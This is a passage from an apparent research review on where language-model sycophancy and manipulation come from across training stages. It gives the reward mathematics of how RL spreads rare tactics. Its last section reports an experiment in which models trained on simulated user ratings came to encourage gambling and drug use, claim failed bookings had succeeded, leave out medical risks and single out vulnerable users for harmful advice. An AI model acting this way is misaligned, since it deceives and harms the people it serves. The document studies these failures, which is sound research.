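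Every base model also deferred to claims in the prompt and gave some sources more weight than others. A professor's statement moved the models further than the same statement from a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and confident wording moved them further than hedged wording. The researchers made ten such comparisons in each base model and its released descendant, on all four question sets, and the direction of the difference matched in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training often widened these differences but seldom reversed them.

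The result was different in conversation, when the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" and offered no reason or alternative. The three base models that could be tested this way gave up at most 20% of their correct answers at any level of firmness, except that Qwen2.5 gave up more of those it was least sure of. They gave up almost none of their firmest answers. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. Models already gave up answers often after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the Tülu 3 lineage, this behaviour peaked at SFT and preference optimisation then reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it increased at every stage.

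### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three published tests to track three model families, including Tülu 3, through training. The pushback test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argues for a wrong one. In the opinion test, the model reads a description of a person's background and views, then answers a question about one of those views. The score is how often the model sides with that person, and 50% is neutral. The advice test measures whether the model responds to personal and moral dilemmas by validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance, and accepting the user's framing of the problem.

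| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
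| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

All scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic. In every row, the SFT checkpoint scores at least 92% as high as the checkpoint after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In these model families, most of the sycophancy was present before any preference training, although many researchers had blamed it on human raters who prefer agreeable answers.

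Scores can still change after SFT, though. OLMo 3's agreement on opinions rose another 11.7 points in its last stage, RL with verifiable rewards (rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a maths answer is right). That is the largest increase after SFT in the table.

The advice test combines behaviours that develop at different stages of training. Base models already accepted the user's framing in more than 90% of their coherent answers to open-ended questions, so SFT could raise the rate only slightly. They validated the user's feelings in 37% to 47% of those answers, and SFT raised this to between 65% and 84%. People who answered the same questions validated the user's feelings 19% of the time. Much of the warm, affirming tone that most users would recognise as flattery therefore comes from SFT.

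Scores for base models are especially easy to misread. Fewer than half of their answers to the advice questions were coherent, and the figures above include only those. In a related test, models had to say whether the writer of a post was at fault, using posts where an online community had decided that the writer was. OLMo 3's base model absolved the writer 99.7% of the time, and SmolLM3's did so 0.2% of the time. Each model gave nearly the same verdict whatever the post said, so these scores don't show that the first is sycophantic or that the second resists sycophancy.

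### Why the studies disagree about pushback

Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly keep their answers when a user objects. In Yang and colleagues' pushback test, however, base models abandoned correct answers between 59% and 78% of the time, more often than the models trained from them. The choice of models cannot fully explain the difference in results, because both teams tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is also Tülu 3's starting point.

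The most likely reason is that the teams applied different kinds of pressure. "Are you sure?" doesn't suggest another answer, whereas every rebuttal in the pushback test suggests a wrong one, sometimes with an invented explanation or a fabricated journal article to support it. When Yao and colleagues had the user suggest an alternative, Llama 3.1's base model switched to it on about half of the questions, regardless of how confident it had been in its original answer. That is fairly close to the 59% that Yang and colleagues report for the same model.

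Half of the rebuttals in the pushback test also come before the question, in a note such as "The answer to the following question is X". Yao and colleagues found deference in every base model in this situation, but the published score combines these rebuttals with objections made in conversation. The format could also matter, because Yang and colleagues had base models respond to an objection by continuing a transcript that ended with "Revised Answer:", and a model that predicts text well would probably give a different answer there. Neither team has tested these explanations.

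Models also sometimes change their answers without any pressure, so a raw count of reversals overstates sycophancy. To control for this, Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, showed each model a short moral story with a verdict that the assistant had supposedly given, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark about having looked at the question again that evening. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B reversed its supposed verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark.

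Even after subtracting this baseline, Huang and Cai found that most of their 30 lineages gave way to users before post-training. This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' findings. But when only two verdicts are possible, an objection to one points to the other, and Yao and colleagues also found exceptions among two-option questions. The two studies used different base models, too, and base models have changed over time.

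Developers now often end pretraining with "mid-training" on smaller, more carefully chosen data, which can include instructions and responses. Before such data entered OLMo 3 7B's training, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a reversal by 24 percentage points more than the neutral remark did. Within 2,000 training steps of the change, this gap had grown to 59 points. In Apertus 8B, the gap stayed low throughout pretraining, at 10 points in the base model, and rose to 27 with SFT. A recent "base model" may therefore already have learned from examples of how an assistant behaves, so its sycophancy doesn't necessarily come from ordinary human writing.

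### Flattery or prediction

A base model that agrees with a wrong answer may just be continuing a document rather than flattering anyone. In most documents, the words "I think the answer is B" are some evidence of what comes next. The opinion test is especially open to this reading. In one item, a man named Mark introduces himself and says he disagrees with a claim about AI research. A question about the claim follows, then two options and the word "Answer:". Nothing in the item introduces an assistant, so the most likely continuation may be the answer Mark would give.

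Much of the effect that Yao and colleagues measured seems to have an even simpler cause. The model may just be more likely to write a letter it has recently seen. As a control, they used the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which gives no information about the right answer. Across the checkpoints, it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. In base models, a stranger described as almost always wrong moved the answer about as far as this bare mention did. A reader weighing evidence would discount that stranger, and a flatterer would have no reason to please him.

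Some of what remains looks like a crude weighing of evidence. In the base models, a professor's claim produced roughly one unit more push than a bare mention. Larger base models also gave the professor more weight relative to the user. The user's opinion had an advantage of 0.5 over the professor's in the smallest Qwen2.5 base model and a disadvantage of 0.5 in the largest. A tendency to please the user should not fade this way as models become better predictors. In OLMo 2's base model, labelling the speakers "User" and "Assistant" was enough to put the professor ahead of the user. But the smaller models also moved further when the user insisted than when a professor stated the answer plainly, which is hard to justify as a judgement about evidence.

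If users reward agreement, RL at first makes it more likely regardless of whether the model was predicting, repeating or flattering. But the reason for the agreement affects how much the sycophancy results can support premise 2. RL can strengthen a tendency to repeat a letter from the prompt, but that tendency is weak evidence that the same model would flatter a user about a bad short story, and even weaker evidence that it would try to make her feel guilty for leaving.

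### When a direction for sycophancy forms

Researchers can also look for sycophancy inside the network. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B write about a character with some trait, such as sycophancy, and about a character with the opposite trait. They kept the passages that were coherent and expressed the right trait, then subtracted the average activations for the opposite trait from those for the trait itself. The result is called a direction. Adding this direction to the activations as the model writes, which researchers call steering, should make the trait more pronounced.

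Directions that could steer the model appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed sooner, but the earliest checkpoints could not write well enough for the method to work. Directions from early base checkpoints could also steer the released model, after all of its post-training. The earliest directions had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final one (1 means identical, 0 unrelated), and this rose steadily over training. Results were broadly similar for Apertus 8B, except that directions for an "evil" character taken during most of its pretraining had almost no effect on the released version.

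This is good evidence that models learn very early to perform sycophancy on request, because the researchers obtained each direction by asking for the trait. It does not establish how often a model is sycophantic without being asked. Steering also intervenes in the network, so a direction that can produce a behaviour when steered may not be one the model follows by itself.

It is also uncertain what the direction represents. Yang and colleagues extracted sycophancy directions from their three released models and found that strong steering made the models answer "Agree" even when the person described in the question disagreed. Part of such a direction may therefore represent saying yes rather than pleasing someone. One kind of sycophancy, emotional validation, was rare among the sycophantic passages by base checkpoints that Moskvoretskii and colleagues classified. This fits the advice test,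 where validation rose sharply with SFT.

### SFT as a second inheritance

During SFT, a model also inherits behaviour from demonstrations that developers choose. Pretraining text includes flatterers, rude strangers and blunt reviewers, while SFT examples mostly show one kind of character, a helpful assistant who is polite and encouraging to everyone. Because the demonstrations come from outside the model, SFT can introduce a behaviour that RL on the base model would rarely have sampled. It can also make existing behaviours harder to elicit. In OLMo 3, SFT made steering towards impoliteness less effective, but steering towards sycophancy or evil became less effective only at the preference stage.

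Yang and colleagues note that larger commercial models generated a sizeable part of the SFT demonstrations they studied. Those models had already gone through preference training, so if human approval made one of them sycophantic, another model could learn sycophancy by imitating its responses. This would be a closer parallel to gene transfer between parasites than pretraining is, because the recipient would get a tactic that selection had already refined for much the same use. It also weakens the claim that preferences are not the cause, because preference training may have indirectly shaped the models trained on this data. The commercial models' training recipes are secret, so Yang and colleagues could not measure the size of this influence.

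They tried to identify which training data encourages sycophancy by measuring how strongly each dataset activates the sycophancy direction. SFT and preference data had similar average scores in two of the three model families, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. In every family, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets.

These dataset scores are weaker evidence than the benchmarks. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of maths problems about invented people, typically like one in which a farmer called Mr. Johnson weighs his cows to check a news report. SmolLM3's consists of summaries, such as one reporting that Michael is pleased with a project's progress. Neither example contains flattery. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring data tends to contain named individuals and words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction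 may respond partly to pleasant writing about people. The preference data is more informative because, in all three families, the responses raters preferred scored higher on average than those they rejected. Preference training therefore does favour this direction, even if it is not the main source of the behaviour.

Post-training also changes which questions a model shifts on under pressure. For each released model, Huang and Cai measured how far pressure moved its verdict on each of 240 questions, then tested whether earlier checkpoints predicted these shifts. A score of 0 means the earlier checkpoint adds nothing to what can be predicted from its answers without pressure, and 1 means it predicts the shifts perfectly. For six models that shared a base with others, the base scored at most 0.15 for pressure from a stated opinion, while each model's own checkpoint after preference optimisation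 scored between 0.85 and 0.98.

In one test story, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Hermes 3 and Meta's own release, both trained from the same Llama 3.1 base model, responded differently when the user disagreed with the verdict they had supposedly given. Hermes 3's probability of reversing that verdict rose from 0.12 without pressure to 0.94, while Meta's rose only from 0.49 to 0.60. Testing the base model alone would have revealed little about which one would yield to disagreement on this story.

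Huang and Cai also examined five versions of OLMo 3 that went straight from the base model to RL, with no SFT or preference optimisation in between. For these, the base scored between 0.33 and 0.94. This gives some support to the idea that RL mostly builds on what the model already has, whereas SFT and preference optimisation rearrange it more thoroughly. But these training runs were not designed to reward agreement, and the result partly depends on how the researchers formatted the conversation. For one of the five, the score fell from 0.81 with plain speaker labels to 0.20 in the model's chat format.

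For sycophancy, premise 2 holds by the time RL usually begins. Models agree with users without being asked to, and they do so often enough that almost any training run will sample it. They inherited some of this tendency from human text, but developers added much of it by training them on examples that the developers selected, and sometimes on examples that another model wrote.

### Deception and other tactics

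None of these studies measured how often a model uses guilt trips, false urgency or false claims of authority on a user who has not asked for them. The closest figures are from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who studied an evil character, defined as actively seeking to harm or manipulate humans. OLMo 3 learned to write this character early. By the end of pretraining, it expressed evil and sycophancy more reliably on request than the other two traits tested.

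Without steering, the base model's continuations of neutral prompts were very rarely evil, with an average evil score of 1.6 out of 100 across three styles of writing. In the style where a character faces a hypothetical situation, the mean was 1.5 and the standard deviation 8.7. This wide spread around a low mean suggests that most continuations scored zero and a few scored much higher. The figures would fit, for instance, if about 3% of them scored around 50. If those few were manipulative, they could easily turn up during RL, but the score does not separate manipulation from other wrongdoing. Advising someone to keep the cash from a lost wallet counts as evil, though it manipulates nobody. The continuations also describe what a fictional character would do, rather than what an assistant would say to a user.

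For most manipulative tactics, the evidence is that models can describe them and perform them on request. Estimating how often a model uses a tactic unasked would require sampling many replies in realistic situations. For a 95% chance of seeing a tactic at least once, the number of replies a tester needs is about three divided by the tactic's rate. That is 3,000 replies for a tactic that appears once in a thousand, and three million for one that appears once in a million. A long RL run could easily sample more replies than the test did.

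The choice of checkpoint matters as much as the number of replies. Huang and Cai tried to identify the 20% of questions on which pressure most affected the released 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. When they used the checkpoint from just before that model's final RL stage, 90% of their selections were correct, compared with only 50% when they used a different model trained from the same base.

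## How reward changes the frequency of a tactic

Premise 3 of the head-start argument is that reinforcement learning (RL) strengthens whatever rewarded behaviour the model samples. The mathematics of RL supports this, but rare tactics complicate it. Even when a tactic's starting rate has little effect on where training would eventually settle, it greatly affects how long training takes to get there.

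### Where training would settle

Developers seldom let RL chase reward without limit, because a model that drifts far from its starting point may produce nonsense that happens to score well. Many training methods therefore maximise

average reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. To calculate it, take the natural logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old probability, and average this over outputs sampled from the new policy. The result is zero if nothing has changed. The positive number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty.

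Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive the policy that achieves the maximum. For every output,

new probability = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Apart from Z, which is the same for every output, the change in an output's probability depends only on its reward.

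Suppose that any output containing a certain tactic earns a reward of 1 and any other output earns 0. Let p be the probability of the tactic before training and q its probability afterwards. The formula then becomes

q ÷ (1 − q) = exp(1/β) × p ÷ (1 − p)

so training multiplies the tactic's odds by exp(1/β). For the tactic to reach a rate of 50%, its odds must reach 1. A tactic that starts at 1 in 10,000 needs a 1/β of about 9.2, while one that starts at 1 in 100 million needs about 18.4. The second tactic is 10,000 times rarer, yet halving the penalty is enough to make up for it.

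Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used a penalty this weak in *Select and Improve*, where they trained a small model on arithmetic with β = 0.05 and a reward of 1 for correct answers. With 1/β = 20, a tactic's frequency would rise from 1 in 100 million to 83% under the formula. Their algorithm also rescales rewards, so the formula is only a rough guide to their runs.

Rarity matters much more when the tactic has only a small advantage. If a flattering answer scores just 0.1 more than an honest one, the same β multiplies the odds of flattery by about 7.4. A model that flatters in 20% of its answers would then do so in 65%, but one that flatters in 1 of every 10,000 answers would only reach about 7 in 10,000.

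*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the same formula to users' mistaken beliefs. Because rewards vary among the responses that agree with the user, it averages exp(reward ÷ β) over them and compares the result with the average over the responses that correct the user. Sycophancy increases if the agreeing responses have the higher average. The exponential gives the most weight to the highest rewards, so a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even when corrections usually score better.

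They also show that the size of the change is proportional to p(1 − p), and conclude that a model confident enough to almost never agree with the mistake is nearly immune. This holds under a strong penalty, but under a weak one the exponential can outweigh the small p(1 − p), as it does when a tactic's frequency rises from 1 in 10,000 to 50%.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward predicts the direction of change, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's own. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then sampled several responses per question from a model and kept the highest-scoring one. Sampling more responses made the chosen answers more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had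 scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. This procedure doesn't alter the model, so reward can change the frequency of a behaviour just by selecting among responses the model already gives.

### Waiting for the first sample

The formula gives the best policy under the penalty, but training has to find it by sampling. Suppose each training step samples 16,384 rollouts, all in situations where the tactic would earn the reward. A tactic with a rate of 1 in 10,000 appears about 1.6 times per step. One with a rate of 1 in 100 million appears about once in 6,100 steps, and a run of 1,000 steps has only a 15% chance of sampling it. Making the tactic 10,000 times rarer doubled the required 1/β, but it multiplies the average wait for the tactic to appear by 10,000.

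Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic runs were much smaller, with at most 256 rollouts per step and 1,000 steps. A run of that size has about a 0.3% chance of sampling the rarer tactic even once, although according to the formula the tactic should end up in 83% of outputs.

Until the tactic appears, training usually gets no information about it. GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a group has no effect on the model if every response earns the same reward, because no response is above or below average. If rewards are 1 or 0 and only the tactic earns a 1, the chance that all G responses in a group fail is (1 − p)^G, where p is the tactic's frequency. For a group of eight and a tactic that appears once in 10,000 responses, that chance is 99.92%. Graded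 rewards, such as approval scores, rarely tie, but training still compares only the responses that the model has sampled.

In principle, RL can strengthen a tactic before it first appears. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) analyses training that applies a fixed penalty to every failed response, even when the whole group fails. The penalty makes failures less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else, including successes the model has never sampled. But when there are only two options, the push each failure gives the tactic is proportional to the tactic's current probability, so a tactic with a probability of 1 in 100 million gains almost nothing.

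### How fast a sampled tactic grows

Most RL for language models uses some form of policy gradient, which changes the model's parameters in the direction that increases expected reward fastest. Consider a model with a single parameter z, the natural logarithm of the tactic's odds. The probability of the tactic is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z))

and a small increase in z raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase. With a reward of 1 for the tactic and 0 for anything else, the expected reward is simply p. Policy gradient therefore increases z at a rate of p(1 − p), if we choose units of time that absorb the learning rate. Multiplying by p(1 − p) again gives the growth of the probability itself:

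growth of p = p²(1 − p)²

When p is small, this is almost exactly p². One factor of p arises because the model learns from the tactic only when it samples it. The other arises because a given change in log-odds has little effect on a probability close to zero.

Evolutionary theorists describe selection with the replicator equation, in which a type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to that share times the difference between its payoff and the average payoff. Here the tactic's payoff is 1 and the average is p, so

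growth of p = p(1 − p)

which is close to p when p is small. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare the two equations and identify the extra factor of probability as the reason policy gradient is so slow to revive rare actions. Solving both equations gives the time a tactic needs to reach a rate of 50%, in the same arbitrary units:

| Starting rate | Replicator equation | Policy gradient |
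|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.2 | 13 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 108 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 18.4 | about 100 million |

The replicator column again shows 9.2 and 18.4 because the distance in log-odds is the same and is covered at a constant speed. Policy gradient takes roughly 1/p, and about half of that time goes to the first doubling, for example from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. In that example, about 99% of the time has passed when the tactic reaches 1 in 100. Someone tracking the tactic's rate would see almost no change for most of the run, then a sudden rise.

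Hennes and colleagues show this slowness in matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails and one wins if the choices match. They had the opponent play heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The policy-gradient player learned to match heads, then took a long time to switch to tails. It received the payoff of every option in each round, so a lack of samples did not cause the delay. If SFT makes a manipulative tactic rare, a later reward for that tactic will also be slow to make it more frequent.

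Other update rules avoid the extra factor. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, rather than its parameters. With two options, this divides the growth of z by p(1 − p), so z grows at a constant rate, which reproduces the replicator equation. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, note that the natural gradient also matches the replicator equation with more than two options. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives similar growth in log-odds for updates that penalise each new policy for moving away from the previous one. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, which maximises the logarithm of the success rate instead of the success rate itself. This multiplies the gradient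 by 1/p, so growth from a small p is again proportional to p.

With any of these methods, the model must sample a tactic before reward can reinforce it. *RL2ML* (2026) notes that MaxRL's gradient estimate is zero when every sample fails. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that sampled replicator-style updates vary more than ordinary policy-gradient updates because they keep a correction for how unlikely the sampled action was. With replicator-style updates, a rare tactic's frequency grows faster on average, but in large jumps on the few occasions when the model samples it.

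The table does not show how many steps a real run would take, because developers use optimisers that rescale gradients and models have billions of parameters. But it suggests that RL should select quickly among tactics that are already common, and the arithmetic experiment supports this. Before RL, Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught a model two methods, working forwards from a starting number or backwards from a result, and the model chose between them at random. Each method suits a different type of problem. After about 40 steps of RL, the model was matching the method to the problem. Over the whole run, its accuracy on problems longer than those used in SFT rose from 47% to 96%. A model that had learned only the forward method improved from 57% to 58%.

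Besides selecting between methods, RL made the model better at using them. A model that had learned only the backward method improved from 39% to 96% on the problems suited to that method, though this improvement took longer than selection between methods. If the same is true of manipulation, RL could make a clumsy tactic more effective as well as more common.

### When an honest answer pays nearly as well

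In the two-option case, the alternative to the tactic earns nothing, but real users often like a friendly, honest answer almost as much as a manipulative one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy with one best output, one mediocre output and many bad ones. If the mediocre output earns as little as the bad ones, policy gradient reaches the best output in a time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the best output's starting probability. If the mediocre output earns an intermediate reward and starts out much more common than the best output, reaching the best output can take far longer.

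The rewards in their simulations show why. Suppose a manipulative answer earns 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, an honest answer earns 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and everything else earns −1. The average reward is about −0.82. A language model computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. In this simplified policy, an output's score grows at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average:

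- honest answer: 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.16
- manipulative answer: 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.0018

The honest answer earns less reward, but its score grows about 90 times faster. As the model comes to give that answer nearly every time, the average reward approaches 0.8. The manipulative answer then has an advantage of only 0.2 and is even rarer than it was at the start.

Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to write responses that met two constraints. When each constraint earned half the reward, the model could learn to meet only the one it had met more often before training. Rewarding only responses that met both could teach it both. There were exceptions, so starting rates were not the only factor.

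In their analysis, penalising the mediocre output helps the best one spread. A developer's attempt to discourage manipulation could therefore backfire. If mild flattery scores fairly well and a false claim of authority scores best, penalising only the flattery could make the false claim spread faster.

Starting rates can decide which tactic prevails even when the tactics earn the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, among equally good options, policy gradient widens the lead of whichever was more common at the start. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between the options would stay the same.

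### New mutations and existing variation

Selection cannot spread a trait that no individual carries, so a population without it has to wait for a mutation. Population geneticists have a standard estimate of this wait. A population of N individuals with two copies of each gene has 2N copies that could mutate. If each copy has a chance μ of the right mutation per generation, about 2Nμ such mutations arise in each generation. Most disappear by chance while they are still rare, even though they are beneficial. If carriers have a small reproductive advantage s, a new mutation has a chance of about 2s of spreading. Mutations that go on to spread therefore arise at a rate of about 4Nμs per generation, and the average wait for one is 1/(4Nμs) generations.

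In a population of 1 million with a mutation rate of 1 in a billion, a particular mutation with a 1% advantage arises about once in 500 generations. Of these, 1 in 50 survives, so the average wait for a surviving mutation is 25,000 generations. According to the replicator equation, with its growth rate multiplied by the 1% advantage, the mutation then takes about 1,450 generations to go from a single copy to half the population. If 1% of the gene copies had already carried the variant when it became useful, it would have reached half in about 460 generations, with no wait.

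These figures depend heavily on how many different mutations would produce the same effect. A rate of 1 in a billion is realistic for one particular change at one position in the DNA. If any of 1,000 mutations would work, the wait falls to 25 generations. If a form of host manipulation requires ten particular mutations, and each has to spread before the next is useful, the waits add up to 250,000 generations. Evolution from scratch is therefore slow mainly when few mutations would help and they have to occur in order.

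A language model that already flatters its users resembles a population with existing variation, because RL can begin selecting immediately. A tactic at 1 in 100 million is more like a new mutation, because it takes 6,100 steps to appear. The resemblance ends there, because offspring inherit a surviving mutation without having to mutate again, while a sampled tactic only changes the model's probabilities. If one update doubles the tactic's rate to 2 in 100 million, the model will still take about 3,000 more steps, on average, to sample it again.

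### What it means for a tactic to be absent

Unlike a gene variant, which can be absent from a population, a tactic almost always has some probability of appearing in a language model's output. The softmax function, which converts the model's scores into probabilities, gives every next token a probability above zero. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every text of finite length has some chance of appearing, including forms of manipulation that nobody has used. The exception is when the sampling software discards the least likely tokens, which sets their probability to zero.

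Premise 2 therefore needs a stricter definition of holding a tactic than giving it some probability. Li and Liu propose a standard called accessible support, which covers the behaviours a model can practically produce with limited samples and computation. A tactic can thus be accessible in a large training run but not in a small one. One way to check whether a tactic is accessible is to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds.

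A tactic is also far more probable than any one text that uses it. If a model gives each token of a particular 50-token guilt trip a probability of 20%, the chance of that exact message is about 1 in 10³⁵. The same model might still guilt-trip users once in 1,000 conversations, because there are so many ways to word a guilt trip.

RL can fail to find a tactic that needs several moves, even when each move is fairly common. If a tactic takes five moves and the model makes each one with a probability of 1%, given the moves before it, the complete tactic appears on average once in 10 billion conversations. Li and Liu describe such behaviours as being behind a barrier. Rewarding only the complete tactic would teach the model nothing in any realistic run. But if the first move earns some reward by itself, RL can make that move common, which gives the model more chances to try the next.

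### Outputs that share parameters

These calculations all assume that each tactic has its own parameter. Tactics actually share parameters, so an update can also change the rates of tactics that the model has never sampled. Shang and colleagues give a formula for this in a simplified policy that describes each output by a list of numbers called features. One part of the growth in an output's score is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The other part is the sum of the same product for every other output, each multiplied by how much the two outputs' features overlap.

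Rewards for other outputs can affect a rare tactic's frequency far more than its own reward does. Suppose false urgency has a probability of 1 in 100 million and would earn 1 more than the average reward. Its own reward contributes 0.00000001 to the push on its frequency. Suppose compliments make up 10% of the model's outputs, earn 0.5 more than average, and have an overlap of 0.1 with false urgency, on a scale where 1 means identical. They contribute 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.005, which is 500,000 times as much. False urgency becomes more common if the total push on it is greater than the average push across everything the model samples, so it could become common enough to sample before it has earned any reward. A rare variant of a worm doesn't become more common in this way when other variants succeed. The overlap can also be negative, in which case rewarding compliments would make false urgency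 rarer.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model in which the effect of shared parameters is easy to see. They used SFT to teach a small Gemma model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labeled A correctly and refused questions labeled B, while Bob did the opposite. The questions were otherwise identical. After SFT, the model chose each character about half the time. The researchers then ran RL only on A questions, rewarding correct answers but not either name. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions.

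The model could still have answered the B questions as Bob, but the reward had made it stop acting as Bob. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately created this link between the two kinds of question, and nobody has mapped the corresponding links between manipulative tactics in an ordinary model. Rewarding flattery could make false urgency more common if both belong to a salesman character that the model learned from human text, or less common if they belong to different characters.

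## When models are trained on user approval

Many chatbots let users give a reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Companies collect these ratings for free, and training on them rewards whatever users like, which can include being flattered or misled. If reinforcement learning (RL) only has to select among a model's existing behaviors, this training should only make manipulation the model already did more common. The best-known experiment on this question found some manipulation of that kind, but it also found that a model moved in small steps from mild encouragement to advice it would almost never have given at the start.

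### An experiment with simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already been through safety training. To simulate users, a language model read each conversation from the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 opening situations, so no training run used the same one twice.

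In each round, the current model held thousands of conversations. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up examples and the bottom-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a preference optimisation method that needs good and bad examples but not matched pairs. Because each round scores fresh samples from the latest model, the procedure works much like reinforcement learning.

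| Setting | What the simulated user wants | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Mostly appropriate advice | Encouraged the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking help | A ticket, table or room, but the booking tool always fails | Mostly acknowledged the problem | Claimed success, ignored the failure or talked the user out of booking |
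| Action advice | Advice on a risky choice, such as skipping medication | Mostly appropriate advice, with some exceptions | Left out the risks and encouraged the choice |
| Political questions | An opinion on a political issue | Often agreed with the user | Agreed with even the most extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because the highest-rated replies often went against the model's safety training and the procedure could find them only by random sampling. They saw the same pattern in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. An earlier version of the method, which only trained the model to imitate the best conversations, gave similar results more slowly.

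All of these conversations lasted one or two turns. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further. The experiment therefore covers tactics that fit into one or two replies, rather than manipulation that builds up slowly.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Most people would not give a therapist high ratings for recommending heroin, so Williams and colleagues also trained models in the therapy setting on a mixture of vulnerable and other users. Vulnerable users gave high ratings to replies that supported their habit, while the others preferred replies that helped them change. The model received notes that described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

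Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to give them harmful advice while treating everyone else much as before. In one pair of test conversations, a man called Mateo had shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised him for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

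Vulnerable users received almost the same amount of harmful advice regardless of their share of the population. In a LessWrong post with the same title as the paper, Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of examples matters more than the share. They point out that a language model can talk about Paris without 5% of its training text being about Paris.

They then made half the users vulnerable and varied the clues that identified them. In one version, the only systematic clue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. The researchers suspect that calling someone gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful with them, and so it tries fewer harmful replies.

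Human writing contains no reason to manipulate people who like red, so the model must have learned to target them during RL, even if it could already write the replies it gave them. RL can therefore teach a model a new condition for using a tactic it already had, and testing the model before RL could not have revealed that condition.

In another version, vulnerable users and other users began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded during the conversation. With only this information, it gave harmful advice in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users, but also in 20% of those with other users.

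General tests are likely to miss behaviour this selective. The 2025 conference version of the paper reports scores on two sycophancy tests and one test of toxic language, where higher means worse:

| Training | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy when judging users' work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
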